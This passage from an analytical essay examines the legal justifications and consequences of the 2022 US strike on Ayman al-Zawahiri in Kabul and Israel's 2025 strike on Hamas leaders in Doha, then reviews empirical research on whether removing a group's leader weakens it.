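The Taliban responded to the American claim on 4 August in *Declaration On the Claim of U.S. President Joe Biden*, issued by their spokesman, Mujāhid (2022). They said they had "no information about Ayman al-Zawahiri's arrival and stay in Kabul" and had ordered an investigation. They again condemned the United States for invading Afghan territory and warned that it would bear the consequences if it did so again. Suhail Shaheen, their designated envoy to the UN, said the government and leadership had not known al-Zawahiri was there, according to RFE/RL's *Taliban Claims It Was 'Unaware' Zawahri Was In Afghanistan, Launches Investigation* (2022). Some Taliban members blamed the Haqqani faction.

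The Taliban's denial that they knew Zawahiri was in Kabul could be partly true. Their supreme leader lives in Kandahar, some 450 kilometres away, and the Haqqanis may not have told him. But the interior minister, himself a Haqqani, controlled the house, so at least part of the government probably knew. The denial also did not help the Taliban much in law. If they knew about Zawahiri, they were unwilling to act against him, and if they did not, they could not be relied on to keep their promise to exclude such people.

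Before the strike, Biden had worried about Mark Frerichs, an American engineer and navy veteran whom militants had kidnapped in Kabul early in 2020. The Americans were negotiating for his release, and after the strike they warned the Taliban not to harm him. The talks continued, and on 19 September the Taliban freed him in exchange for Bashir Noorzai, an Afghan drug trafficker serving a life sentence in the United States.

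The Taliban did worse in the talks over Afghanistan's frozen reserves. The United States had frozen about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's money when the Taliban took Kabul, and in 2022 the two sides were discussing how to return half of it. In mid-August the American envoy, Thomas West, ruled out sending the money to the central bank in the near term, citing Zawahiri's presence as a reason to fear that funds would reach terrorists. A month later the United States put $3.5 billion into a foundation in Geneva that the Taliban do not control. American officials already doubted the central bank's independence, so they might have done the same without the strike, but the discovery of Zawahiri left the Taliban with little argument against it.

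### A justification that Washington hardly gave

Lawyers outside the government had to infer much of the American legal case. At the briefing on 1 August, the official said only that a small group of government lawyers had confirmed that Zawahiri was a lawful target because of his "continuing leadership role in al Qaeda" and his part in its attacks. Like Koh in his statement about bin Laden, the official gave a legal basis for killing the man but not for doing so in another country. Responsible Statecraft (2022) asked the White House and the Pentagon for their legal justification and got no reply.

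Martin found no letter reporting the Kabul strike to the Security Council, although Article 51 requires one. Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, supposed that the administration was relying on the letter the United States had sent in 2001. Martin thinks that letter cannot plausibly cover a strike two decades later, after the United States had declared the war in Afghanistan over.

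The silence was not general American practice. On 23 August the United States struck militias in Syria, and Biden openly cited self-defence under Article 51, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security records. The CIA's involvement probably explains the difference, because the American government seldom discusses the legal basis of covert action in public. The silence still left other states without a stated claim to accept or reject. *Digest of state practice* (Nessa, Hasar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how governments justified force in the second half of 2022, has an entry for the Syrian strikes but none for the killing of Zawahiri.

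### Was there still a war with al-Qaeda?

The first argument for the strike, which Koh had also made about bin Laden, is that the United States was at war with al-Qaeda, so its leader was a lawful target. Chesney is almost certain that the administration's lawyers reasoned this way. They have long held that the conflict extends to wherever al-Qaeda operates. Until 2021 they did not need that disputed theory in Afghanistan, because nearly everyone agreed there was a war there. After the withdrawal, Chesney observes, a strike in Kabul depended on that theory just as one in Somalia did.

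Saul rejects the claim of a global armed conflict with al-Qaeda. He argues that, on the more common view, lawyers must look for intense fighting in each country separately, and a conflict ends when the fighting does. On that view, the conflict in Afghanistan ended with the American withdrawal, if not earlier, because the Americans there had mostly been fighting the Taliban. He also does not think al-Qaeda's branches in Yemen, Somalia and the Sahara can be treated as one worldwide enemy, because in practice they run themselves.

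Schmitt and Biggerstaff assume that an armed conflict existed and ask only whether the Americans followed its rules. On that assumption, they make a strong case that the strike was lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which takes a narrower view than the United States of who may be attacked, would allow attacks at any time on a member of an armed group who has a "continuous combat function". A leader who makes operational decisions has one. The Americans carefully verified the target, chose a weapon and a moment that spared the family, and could expect a large military gain with little or no civilian harm.

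It is harder to establish whether Zawahiri still made operational decisions. American officials spoke of his "strategic direction" and his calls for attacks. Saul replies that this could describe a preacher or propagandist, whom the Red Cross would not treat as a fighter. He gives too little weight to the officials' other claim, that Zawahiri took part in al-Qaeda's attacks and gave them operational support. But the officials produced no evidence for that claim, and even Chesney allows that Zawahiri's reduced role may have made the question harder to answer.

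CIA officers fired the missiles. Because they do not belong to the armed forces, Martin also thinks they have no soldier's immunity and could face prosecution for the killing even if Zawahiri was a lawful target. Chesney, who addresses only American law, sees no serious argument that it bars the CIA from carrying out such strikes.

### Self-defence without an imminent attack

A war with al-Qaeda would not by itself permit a missile strike in Afghanistan, which was not at war with the United States. To justify the strike, the United States had to rely on self-defence, but it was hard to identify the attack it was defending against.

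The threat from Zawahiri was probably not imminent. In July 2022 the UN team that monitors sanctions on al-Qaeda concluded that the group posed no immediate international threat from Afghanistan because it "lacks an external operational capability". After the strike, American intelligence agencies also assessed that al-Qaeda could not launch attacks on the United States or its interests abroad from Afghan territory. The American government may have known more than it published, but it never claimed that Zawahiri was about to attack.

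The administration could also rely on a theory that, according to Haque, the Obama and Trump administrations shared. Under this theory, an armed attack triggers a right of self-defence that lasts as long as hostilities with the group continue, even if no further attack is under way or imminent. The attack of 11 September 2001 would therefore justify the strike.

Haque considers the theory fundamentally flawed. Saul objects that self-defence exists to stop an attack and ends when the attack does. If it lasted until the last leader was dead, a state could keep striking a beaten enemy forever in case it recovered. Saul accepts that a series of smaller attacks could add up to an armed attack, but finds no such series since 2001, and dates al-Qaeda's last attempt on the United States to a foiled plot against the New York subway in 2009. That understates the record, because in December 2019 a gunman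 in contact with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch killed three American sailors at a naval base in Florida. Saul could still answer that the branch is a separate group and that a single shooting is a crime for the police to handle.

Brian Cox, a former American army lawyer, supports the strike in *Al-Zawahiri Strike, Article 51 Self-Defense, and Future Implications for the AUMF* (Cox, 2022), but calls it "misleading" to describe the killing of a presumably unarmed man on a balcony as a response to an imminent attack. He argues that each strike need not be justified separately as self-defence. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, he points out, the campaign to free Kuwait was an act of defence, but an American pilot who bombed an Iraqi tank did not have to show that the tank was about to fire. In the same way, he argues, the United States could attack al-Qaeda's leader as part of hostilities that had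 never stopped.

The comparison fits the target well but the territory poorly, because the Iraqi tanks belonged to the state that had invaded Kuwait, while Afghanistan had not attacked anyone. Cox would judge strikes on armed groups under customary law instead of Article 51, because in his view an attack on al-Qaeda does not directly involve relations between Afghanistan and the United States. That reasoning is hard to accept when the missiles land in a national capital. His approach would also remove the host state's main legal protection when a foreign power is using force on its soil.

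Supporters of the strike have a stronger case on whether the Taliban were willing to act. Chesney has little doubt that they were "unwilling" to deal with Zawahiri. Martin replies that Washington should have asked them first, though he allows that the risk of a leak may have excused its decision not to ask Pakistan about bin Laden. The fear of a leak was, if anything, more justified in Kabul, because the Americans would have had to request an arrest from a government whose police answered to Sirajuddin Haqqani, whom they linked to Zawahiri's house.

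The United States therefore had a stronger case in Kabul than in Abbottabad for not warning the host state, but a weaker case that it faced a threat. The weakness on the threat is more serious, because a host's unwillingness to stop an attack matters only if there is an attack to stop, and Martin and Saul are right that the United States never showed there was one.

### Justice or defence

Biden announced that "justice has been delivered", and the official who briefed reporters spoke of bringing "closure" to those who mourned the victims of the 2001 attacks. Saul takes such language literally and calls the killing an extrajudicial execution, or revenge for past crimes. Martin argues that the government has to show that the strike was lawful and that without such proof it was "mere revenge", but he does not claim to have proved it unlawful.

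Leaders often celebrate an enemy's death as justice, so the president's words do not by themselves make the strike unlawful. But the objection has force because the other justifications are so weak. Without an armed conflict or a threat, the only remaining justification is Zawahiri's part in the murder of nearly three thousand people, for which the United States could have prosecuted and sentenced him in court, as Israel did with Eichmann.

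If the law of war did not apply, the rules for police did, and under those rules a man standing on a balcony posed no danger that justified killing him. The United States has long denied that its human rights treaties bind it abroad. Saul answers with Carter v. Russia, a 2021 case in which the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for poisoning the defector Alexander Litvinenko in London. The court reasoned that state agents who kill a chosen person exercise power over his life wherever he is. Its rulings do not bind the United States, but it is difficult to explain why this reasoning would not also apply to a missile strike.

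### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan since the strike

Kirby said the strike proved that Afghanistan was not a safe haven for al-Qaeda. The best public evidence on whether the Taliban changed their conduct comes from the UN Security Council's sanctions monitors. They rely largely on information from governments, which do not always agree with one another and some of which are hostile to the Taliban.

The Taliban seem to have been more careful for a time. Amu TV, an Afghan broadcaster, described an earlier UN report that the Taliban had moved al-Qaeda's leaders to rural strongholds, while lower-ranking members lived in Kabul, monitored by Taliban intelligence. The Taliban's spokesman called it false information.

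Al-Qaeda's leaders may have left Kabul, but the UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (December 2025) says that senior commanders were reportedly living there and that the Taliban continued "to host and support the group". Sayf al-Adl, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, had declared Afghanistan a safe haven in 2024 and urged loyal members to go there for training. Some members had reportedly taken posts in the Taliban's security forces, and the Haqqani network was still al-Qaeda's closest ally. The Taliban told the monitors that there were no al-Qaeda members in the country and that they were complying fully with the Doha agreement.

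Two months later, the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) added that no UN member state supported the Taliban's claim that Afghanistan was free of terrorist groups. It named two leaders of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, Osama Mahmoud and Yahya Ghauri, who were reported to be in Kabul. The December report had placed Ghauri in Paktika province, which suggests how uncertain the information is.

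The next report, from summer 2026, was less alarming about al-Qaeda's reach. The monitors judged its senior leadership marginal and its ability to attack abroad unclear, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. They also found that al-Qaeda was working with the Afghan Taliban and the Pakistani Taliban, a separate armed group, to threaten Pakistan, as summarised in FDD's *UN report* (2026). A former coordinator of the monitoring team disputes parts of the monitors' assessment.

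In October 2025, Pakistan reportedly carried out air strikes inside Afghanistan, including one in Kabul aimed at the Pakistani Taliban's leader, Noor Wali Mehsud. The Afghan authorities said the noise over the city was a sonic boom, and an audio message attributed to Mehsud soon appeared as proof that he was alive.

On this evidence, the strike did not stop the Taliban from sheltering al-Qaeda. They keep tight control of the group and limit its activities abroad, which is part of what they promised at Doha. Fear of another missile may be one reason, but in July 2022, shortly before the strike, the monitors had already reported that al-Qaeda was holding back to avoid embarrassing its hosts.

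## Israel's strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar, 2025

On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas's political leaders in Doha, the capital of Qatar, while they were considering an American proposal to end the war in Gaza. The strike killed six people but none of its main targets. Qatar had openly hosted the leaders since 2012, whereas the Taliban denied knowing that Zawahiri lived in Kabul. American and Israeli officials often travelled to Doha to negotiate with Hamas through Qatari mediators. Qatar was also a close American ally and hosted the largest US air base in the Middle East, outside Doha.

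### How Hamas came to have an office in Doha

Hamas's leaders abroad used to live in Damascus but fell out with the Syrian government during the civil war. According to Qatari officials, the United States asked Qatar in 2011 to give the group a base so that Washington could communicate with it indirectly. The office opened the next year "with US blessing", according to AFP's *What we know about Israel's attack* (2025).

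Israel knew about the office and made use of it. From 2018 Israeli governments let Qatar send money to Gaza, which Hamas governed, hoping to keep the territory quiet. A Qatari official put the sum at $30 million a month. The payments did not prevent the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Qatar then mediated between the two sides with Egypt and the United States. The talks produced a week's truce in November 2023 and a ceasefire of about two months early in 2025, and Hamas released hostages during both. David Barnea, the director of Mossad, went to Doha several times to negotiate.

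American support for the arrangement wavered. In November 2024, after Hamas rejected another hostage proposal, the Biden administration told Qatar that it should no longer host the group's leaders. Qatar temporarily suspended its mediation but did not expel them. In March 2025, President Trump's hostage envoy met Hamas officials in Doha.

Qatar also believed it had a promise that nobody would attack the Hamas leaders on its territory. Linn (2025), in *Did Netanyahu violate Mossad-US pledge made to Qatar?*, summarises a Washington Post column in which Qatari sources said both Israeli and American officials had given this assurance.

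### The strike of 9 September

All of Hamas's leaders outside Gaza reportedly attended the meeting. The Irish Times' *‘No indication’ Doha strike killed Hamas leadership, says Israel* (2025) names five of them. Khalil al-Hayya led the Gaza organisation and the negotiating team, Zaher Jabarin led Hamas in the West Bank, Khaled Mashaal was its head abroad, and Muhammad Darwish chaired its Shura council, a consultative body. The fifth was Nizar Awadallah, a veteran of the movement.

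Mossad had recently drawn up a plan to kill the leaders with agents on the ground, but declined to carry it out. Shih, Rubin and colleagues (2025) report in *Now it's Bibi v. the Mossad!* that Mossad's director, David Barnea, opposed killing the men in Qatar, partly because it would damage the agency's relations there. Israel's air force struck instead, working with the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. According to The Wall Street Journal, the jets fired long-range missiles from over the Red Sea. American officials said they had tried to warn Qatar, but its prime minister said their call came ten minutes after the attack.

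The missiles killed a Qatari security officer and five Hamas men, including al-Hayya's son Humam and the director of al-Hayya's office. Hamas described the five as members of the delegation and their escorts. A Qatari official in charge of relations with Israel was supposed to be at the site and narrowly escaped, according to Ynet's *Qatari official narrowly escapes Israeli airstrike*. Israeli officials at first presented the strike as a success, but a week later a senior Israeli intelligence official conceded in Axios' *Israel's Qatar attack was a costly failure* (2025) that none of the top leaders had died.

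### Why the missiles missed the leaders

Israeli officials initially suspected that either the missiles had carried too little explosive or the leaders had moved to another part of the building, according to an unconfirmed television report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Growing Israeli security establishment assessment is that Doha strike failed*. Gulf News' *Mossad refused Qatar ground operation* reports that Israel had avoided larger warheads for fear of mass casualties in Doha. Initial findings reported by The Jerusalem Post suggested that the leaders had been in a different room from the one Israel targeted.

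Qatari and Hamas sources say the leaders were in a different building. Turkish media published the most detailed account, an internal Hamas inquiry, which Rosen (2026) summarises in *A Year Later*. By that account, the leaders arrived in disguise and gave up their phones. Humam al-Hayya then insisted on moving them to another building, where their discussion began at 2.12 p.m. The first missiles landed at 3.46 p.m. Israel fired twelve, and some hit Khalil al-Hayya's office and family home.

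On these timings, the leaders had been in the other building for more than an hour and a half before the strike, although an Israeli headline described them as escaping "moments before attack". An investigation by Alaraby TV, an Arabic channel, put the change of venue even earlier, several days before the strike, according to Gulf Times' *Alaraby airs special investigative report 9/9... Israel’s Failed Attempt* (2026).

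If either account is right, larger warheads would probably have killed more bystanders without reaching the leaders. But both accounts rely on people close to the targets, and Hamas has an interest in crediting its own precautions. The Shin Bet opened a review of both the intelligence on the leaders' whereabouts and the choice of precision munitions, according to Ynet's *Shin Bet probes intelligence failures in Qatar strike against Hamas leaders*. The Americans who killed Zawahiri had spent months learning one man's habits in one house, while Israel had to catch several people during a single meeting of a kind its own officials considered rare.

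### Israel's case and the bin Laden comparison

Netanyahu and his defence minister, Israel Katz, linked the decision to strike that day to a Hamas shooting in Jerusalem on 8 September that killed six people. According to FDD's Long War Journal (2025), however, security officials told Army Radio that they had acted on an intelligence opportunity, not in direct response to the shooting.

The reason for the strike matters legally because retaliation is not self-defence. Israel could argue, much as Cox did about al-Qaeda, that it was already at war with Hamas and did not need a new attack to justify each strike. That argument would help show that Israel could lawfully attack Hamas's commanders, but not that it could do so in Qatar.

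In a statement on 10 September, quoted by Israel National News, Netanyahu accused Qatar of harbouring and financing terrorists. He said Israel "did exactly what America did" in Afghanistan and in killing bin Laden in Pakistan, and that the countries that had applauded the United States should now applaud Israel. He told Qatar and all other states harbouring terrorists that "you either expel them or you bring them to justice", or Israel would act itself.

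Governments did applaud, as Netanyahu said, but welcoming a man's death does not necessarily mean accepting a rule that permits entering other countries. Netanyahu also cited Security Council Resolution 1373 of September 2001, which requires states to deny terrorists a safe haven. The resolution does not authorise anyone to bomb a state that fails to do so, and the Council has never put Hamas on its list of terrorist groups.

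Qatar replied the same day. Its Foreign Ministry said in *Qatar Strongly Condemns Statements by Netenyahu Regarding the Israeli Attack on Qatar* that it hosted the Hamas office as part of mediation requested by the United States and Israel, and that delegations from both countries had attended the talks. It added that there had been no al-Qaeda negotiating delegation after 2001. This last point is Qatar's strongest, because Israel was waiting for an answer from the men it tried to kill, whereas the United States had nothing to discuss with bin Laden. Netanyahu's complaint about money was also awkward, because Israeli governments had approved the transfers to Gaza.

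The leaders' role as negotiators may have directly protected them under the law of war, which forbids attacks on a *parlementaire*, an envoy whom one side has authorised to communicate with the other. The rule developed for people who crossed the lines with a white flag. It is debatable whether it also covers a delegation that lives in a mediator's capital and talks through intermediaries.

### Was Qatar "unwilling"?

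The Americans had not told Pakistan in advance because they feared a leak, but that hardly justified Israel's secrecy about men whom Qatar hosted openly. Israel could have asked Qatar to arrest or expel them at any time. A request would have spoiled only a surprise attack, since the likely result of a refusal or a leak was that the men would move to another country.

There is still a serious case against Qatar. The retired Israeli general Yossi Kuperwasser argues in The Media Line's *‘Hamas’ Leadership Was Not Hit,’ Qatari Expert Tells TML* that other governments had warned Qatar "again and again" about hosting Hamas, and that it cannot now "hide behind" sovereignty. Qatar showed no sign of wanting to prosecute the leaders, and it let them stay after the Biden administration asked it not to. A host should not be able to give an armed group permanent immunity by calling itself a mediator.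 If the men in Doha were directing attacks and Qatar had refused a clear request to stop them, Israel could fairly have called Qatar unwilling.

Israel's own conduct is the main difficulty with that argument. Israel was still using the Doha talks, and it could not reasonably rely on Qatar's hospitality while treating it as a refusal to cooperate. Before striking, Israel would have had to withdraw from the arrangement, tell Qatar so, and give it time to respond, but Netanyahu issued his public ultimatum the day after the strike.

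The case also exposes a gap in the "unwilling or unable" test, which assumes that a host's only job is to suppress the group. Qatar had taken on the job of keeping Hamas's leaders within reach, which it could not do if it arrested them. Deeks's six factors allow a host to choose its own means of dealing with a threat, but they offer little guidance when the attacking state is also taking part in those means.

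### The Security Council and the Doha summit

Qatar, unlike Pakistan in 2011, took its complaint to the Security Council. It sent a formal letter within a day, and the members met on 11 September. All fifteen, including the United States, agreed to a statement (Nichols, 2025, *UN Security Council, with US support, condemns strikes on Qatar*). In the *Security Council Press Statement on Doha Strikes*, they condemned the strikes on "the territory of a key mediator" and supported Qatar's sovereignty, without naming Israel. A press statement has no legal force, and this one, unlike Resolution 138 in 1960, did not ask for reparation. It was still much more critical than the Council's response to the 2011 raid in Pakistan, which welcomed bin Laden's death.

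At the Security Council meeting, the American representative, Dorothy Shea, repeated Trump's view that bombing Qatar advanced neither Israel's goals nor America's, though she called eliminating Hamas a worthy aim. The Israeli ambassador, Danny Danon, raised bin Laden again. He said that in 2011 people had asked why a terrorist had found shelter in Pakistan, not why the Americans had gone there to kill him. The ambassador of Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council in 2025, rejected the comparison.

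Arab and Islamic leaders meeting in Doha on 15 September urged states to take effective legal measures against Israel and to review their diplomatic and economic ties with it. Tamsut (2025), in *Middle East*, describes this as a call for preventive action. The summit imposed no sanctions, and the Arab states that had relations with Israel kept them. Netanyahu said the same day that Israel should prepare for "some sort" of isolation.

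### The apology and the American guarantee

Netanyahu apologised on 29 September in a telephone call with Qatar's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani. Netanyahu was visiting the White House, and Trump was also on the call. The American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Trump's Call with Prime Minister Netanyahu of Israel* (2025) reproduces the White House's account, in which Netanyahu expressed "deep regret" that the strike had unintentionally killed a Qatari serviceman. He also expressed regret that Israel had "violated Qatari sovereignty" by targeting Hamas's leaders during hostage negotiations, and affirmed that Israel would not carry out such an attack again. The three leaders agreed to set up a joint mechanism for settling grievances.

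The admission went further than any Argentina got from Israel in 1960, but the wording comes from the White House. In the version Netanyahu's office released, he expressed regret for the death and said that Israel had "no plan" to violate Qatar's sovereignty again and that he had given Trump that commitment. He did not express regret in either version for trying to kill the Hamas leaders.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, under which the United States will regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. It will respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. No Arab country had received such an explicit guarantee before, according to CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*.

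The guarantee is weaker than a treaty because the Senate did not vote on it, a later president can revoke it, and its last section rules out any right that Qatar could enforce in court. The order names no potential attacker, so as written it covers Israel as well as Iran, which had fired missiles at the American base in Qatar that June.

### What the strike did to the ceasefire talks

The strike disrupted the talks. Qatar made an apology a key condition for resuming its mediation, according to an Axios report quoted in L'Orient Today's *Netanyahu apologizes to Qatar PM for strike in Trump-led call*. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, later told CBS that the Americans had lost the Qataris' confidence and that Hamas had gone underground, which made its leaders much harder to reach.

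Mediation resumed as soon as Netanyahu apologised by phone. That evening, Qatari and Egyptian officials gave Trump's new peace plan to a Hamas delegation, according to Qatar's Foreign Ministry (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson*, 2025). Indirect talks followed in Egypt, and al-Hayya, one of the men Israel had tried to kill a month earlier, took part. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October.

Israel's intentions can only be inferred. The strike is better evidence that Netanyahu was willing to risk the talks than that he had decided to end them, because Israel accepted a ceasefire a month later. Hamas said the strike showed that Israel wanted to prevent an agreement, and an analyst in The Times of Israel's *Expert* concluded that Israel had given up on negotiating. That was a reasonable reading in September, before the ceasefire.

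Some commentators believe the failed strike hastened the ceasefire by angering Trump and the Gulf states into pressing Netanyahu harder. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and one of his negotiators, gave this view some support when he told CBS that Trump had felt the Israelis were getting "out of control". The timing also fits, as the apology, the guarantee and the peace plan all came on the same day. But Israeli troops were also advancing into Gaza City that month and Arab governments were urging Hamas to accept a deal, so it is unclear how much the strike contributed.

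The attack did not remove the leadership that Israel had aimed at. On 20 July 2026 Hamas named al-Hayya its overall leader, as al-Mughrabi (2026) reported in *Who is Hamas' new leader Khalil Al-Hayya?*

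## What the operations share, and what removing a leader does to an organisation

The abduction of Eichmann and the attacks in Abbottabad, Kabul and Doha differed in method and result, but the disputes that followed had much in common.

| | Eichmann, Argentina, 1960 | Bin Laden, Pakistan, 2011 | Zawahiri, Afghanistan, 2022 | Hamas leaders, Qatar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To put him on trial | To kill him unless he surrendered | To kill him | To kill several leaders at once (none of them died) |
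| Means | Agents, a safe house and an airliner | Helicopters and commandos | Two missiles from a drone | Missiles from fighter jets |
| Warning to host | None | None | None | None from Israel; by Qatar's account, an American call came after the attack |
| Attacker's claim | "Volunteers" took him with his consent (false) | War with al-Qaeda, and self-defence | His continuing role in al-Qaeda; later, Afghanistan "unwilling or unable" to act | Hosts must expel terrorists or try them |
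| Host's response | Demanded his return and went to the Security Council | Welcomed his death, then protested and held an inquiry | Condemned the strike and denied knowing he was there | Went to the Security Council and demanded an apology |
| Redress | Apology and joint statement; Eichmann stayed in Israel | None | None | Apology, by the White House's account, and an American security guarantee |

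Only Argentina and Qatar got redress. One difference is that they could complain without embarrassment, whereas Pakistan and the Taliban would have had to explain why al-Qaeda's leader was on their territory. The gravity of the breach does not account for the outcome, since the raid on Abbottabad killed five people and the abduction of Eichmann from Argentina killed nobody.

But both apologies came from Israel. The United States never apologised, perhaps because it risked less by not doing so. *Five Questions About the Assassination of Ayman al-Zawahiri*, by Best, Leiter and Lahiri, notes that Washington also gave Iraq no notice before it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in 2020. Iraq's parliament voted to expel American troops, but the government later let them stay. Iraq had little to hide, since its prime minister said he had been due to meet Soleimani that day, yet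 it got no apology either. This suggests that whether an attacker apologises depends more on its power than on the host's embarrassment, although five cases are too few to be sure.

### Seizing for trial and killing to prevent

By 1960 Eichmann no longer commanded anyone. Israel wanted him for what he had done during the war, so nobody had to predict what he would do next. The abduction had served its purpose once a court had heard the evidence and judged him.

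Governments justified killing bin Laden, Zawahiri and the Hamas leaders largely as a way to prevent future attacks. This justification depends on a prediction that the organisation will do less harm without its leader. If the prediction is wrong, the operation has failed even if it kills the leader. The prediction also matters in law, because it is hard to call a killing necessary for self-defence if it does not reduce the threat.

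Some operations have both purposes. In February 1999 Turkish agents seized Abdullah Öcalan in Kenya and flew him to Turkey to stand trial. He had founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), whose war with the Turkish state had killed nearly 30,000 people. Turkey also hoped his capture would end the war.

### Four conditions

A comparison of these operations suggests that removing someone prevents harm only under four conditions:

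1. The target is one body in one place.
2. The attacker can find the target and reach it.
3. Removing the target ends the target's own activity.
4. A replacement takes a long time to arrive, or is worse at the job.

Scholars have studied the last condition most. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), argues that killing or capturing an organisation's leader to weaken or end it, usually called decapitation, can work only if the leader matters to the group and is hard to replace. The other conditions get less attention because people nearly always meet two of them. A person is in one place at a time and stops acting when dead, but neither has to be true of software.

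Eichmann met the first three conditions, and he had no organisation behind him, so replacement was not an issue. Finding him was the hard part, and Israel nearly failed to do it through its own neglect.

Bin Laden took almost ten years to find, and Zawahiri about twice as long. Bin Laden's death removed a leader who was still sending al-Qaeda instructions, but his deputy, Zawahiri, soon replaced him. The effect of Zawahiri's death is less clear because there are doubts about whether he still directed attacks.

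In Doha, Israel failed to kill the Hamas leaders it targeted. A committee of five had run the group since its last overall leader died in October 2024, so killing one or two members would still have left the others in charge.

A leader can continue to lead after capture. *Leadership decapitation in civil war* (Erdoğdu, 2025) traces how Öcalan led the PKK from his cell. He first offered concessions, and the PKK declared a ceasefire, which many scholars count as a success for decapitation. But the Turkish state did not negotiate seriously, so he sided with the hardliners and backed a return to violence. His imprisonment also left the PKK with two centres of leadership, one in prison and one in the field, and any settlement had to satisfy both.

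Erdoğdu concludes that Öcalan's arrest helped to end the conflict in the short run but made it harder to end later. Still, a leader who is captured rather than killed can be useful to the state decades later. In February 2025 Öcalan called on the PKK to disband, and in May it announced that it would.

### Jordan's count

Jenna Jordan, then a doctoral student in political science at the University of Chicago, published one of the first large studies of decapitation in 2009. She examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a government had removed a leader or another senior figure. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she counted a case as a success only if the group was inactive for two years afterwards, and 17 per cent of cases met that standard. Large, old and religious groups were the hardest to destroy this way.

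Jordan also compared groups that had lost leaders with groups that had not. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that 70 per cent of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed, a higher rate than among those that lost them. She inferred that decapitation often prolongs a group's life.

Her figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Governments hunt the leaders of groups that are dangerous and durable, and the longer a group lasts, the more time its enemies have to catch its leader. Long-lived groups would therefore be overrepresented among those that lost a leader even if the loss had no effect on how long a group survived.

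Jordan later set out a theory of why groups survive the loss of leaders, and in The Cipher Brief she gives two main reasons, bureaucracy and popular support. A group with offices, written rules and a chain of command can fill a vacancy as a company does, and one with local support can replace the money and recruits it loses. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), she applied the theory to al-Qaeda and concluded that the deaths of bin Laden and other senior figures were unlikely to cause a significant decline.

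Her 2019 book extended the statistics to more than 1,000 cases in 180 groups, according to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review (2021). She still expected decapitation to have little effect on al-Qaeda, Hamas or the Islamic State, according to a review published by NDU Press (2023).

### Price's survival model

Bryan Price, a US Army officer who had taught at West Point, thought two years was too short a test. He compared it to rejecting chemotherapy because the patient looks worse in the first months. He studied how long groups lasted, using 207 that were active between 1970 and 2008. With a few exceptions, each had carried out at least four attacks, one or more of them fatal. Together, the groups lost a top leader to death or capture 204 times. Price treated a group as finished after two years without an attack.

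In his data, 70 per cent of the groups that had lost a leader were gone by 2008, whereas Jordan's 70 per cent referred to groups that had kept theirs. The two studies cover different groups and years, so the raw percentages are a poor guide to the effect of decapitation.

Price therefore used a survival model, which medical researchers use to compare treated and untreated patients. The model estimates a hazard rate, which is roughly a group's chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. Losing a leader multiplied that rate by 3.6 to 6.7, depending on whether Price assumed that the effect lasted one year, two years or the rest of the group's life. His method also removes part of the bias in Jordan's comparison, because it counts a group as having lost its leader only from the year of the loss.

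The effect was much weaker for older groups. In Price's model, the multiplier for a group *t* years old is e^(2.17 − 0.073*t*). That comes to about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2 after twenty, by which point he thinks there may be no effect.

Group size made no significant difference. Religious groups were generally harder to end than nationalist ones, but among groups that lost their leader, religious ones were almost five times more likely to end. This conflicts with Jordan's finding that religious groups are the most resistant to decapitation.

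Price's model cannot rule out that a leader's capture and the group's collapse had the same cause. Police who have thoroughly infiltrated a group are likely to catch its leader and then its other members, and the group may collapse whether or not they catch the leader first.

### Johnston's comparison of hits and misses

Patrick Johnston, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, avoided much of this problem by studying failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) covers 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leader of an insurgency, 46 of which succeeded. The attempts come from a sample of 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003.

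Governments may choose to strike when they are already winning or desperate, but luck largely decides whether the leader survives. In 1916 American agents got into Pancho Villa's camp and poisoned his coffee. He drank at least half and was only slightly ill. If luck decides who survives, the groups whose leaders survived show roughly what would have happened to the other groups had their leaders lived.

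Johnston found that successful and failed attempts did not differ significantly in the government's wealth, regime type, army size, terrain or distance from the capital. Countries where attempts succeeded had somewhat larger populations, though this difference was only borderline significant. He also excluded operations in which the leader had escaped before the attack, because the leader's foresight may have saved him. That rule might exclude the strike on Doha, if Hamas's account of its leaders' precautions is right.

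In years when an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, because in an average year only about 9 per cent of the campaigns in Johnston's data ended and about 5 per cent ended in a government victory. Killings and attacks by insurgents also fell after successful attempts, but this result appeared only when Johnston controlled for region and method of attack.

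The comparison shows that a successful attempt is better than a failed one, but not whether a government should try at all, because a failure might make things worse. Johnston tested this by matching years with attempts to similar years without any. Successes still raised the chance of the war ending, by about 28 percentage points, and he found no clear sign that failures did harm. He calls these results more speculative because governments did not choose at random when to make an attempt.

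Success also varied with the method of attack. Raids removed the leader in 64 per cent of attempts and bombings in 29 per cent, which fits the outcomes in Abbottabad and Doha. Johnston's data end before armed drones were common, so they are of little use for judging the strike in Kabul.

### The same method, a different answer

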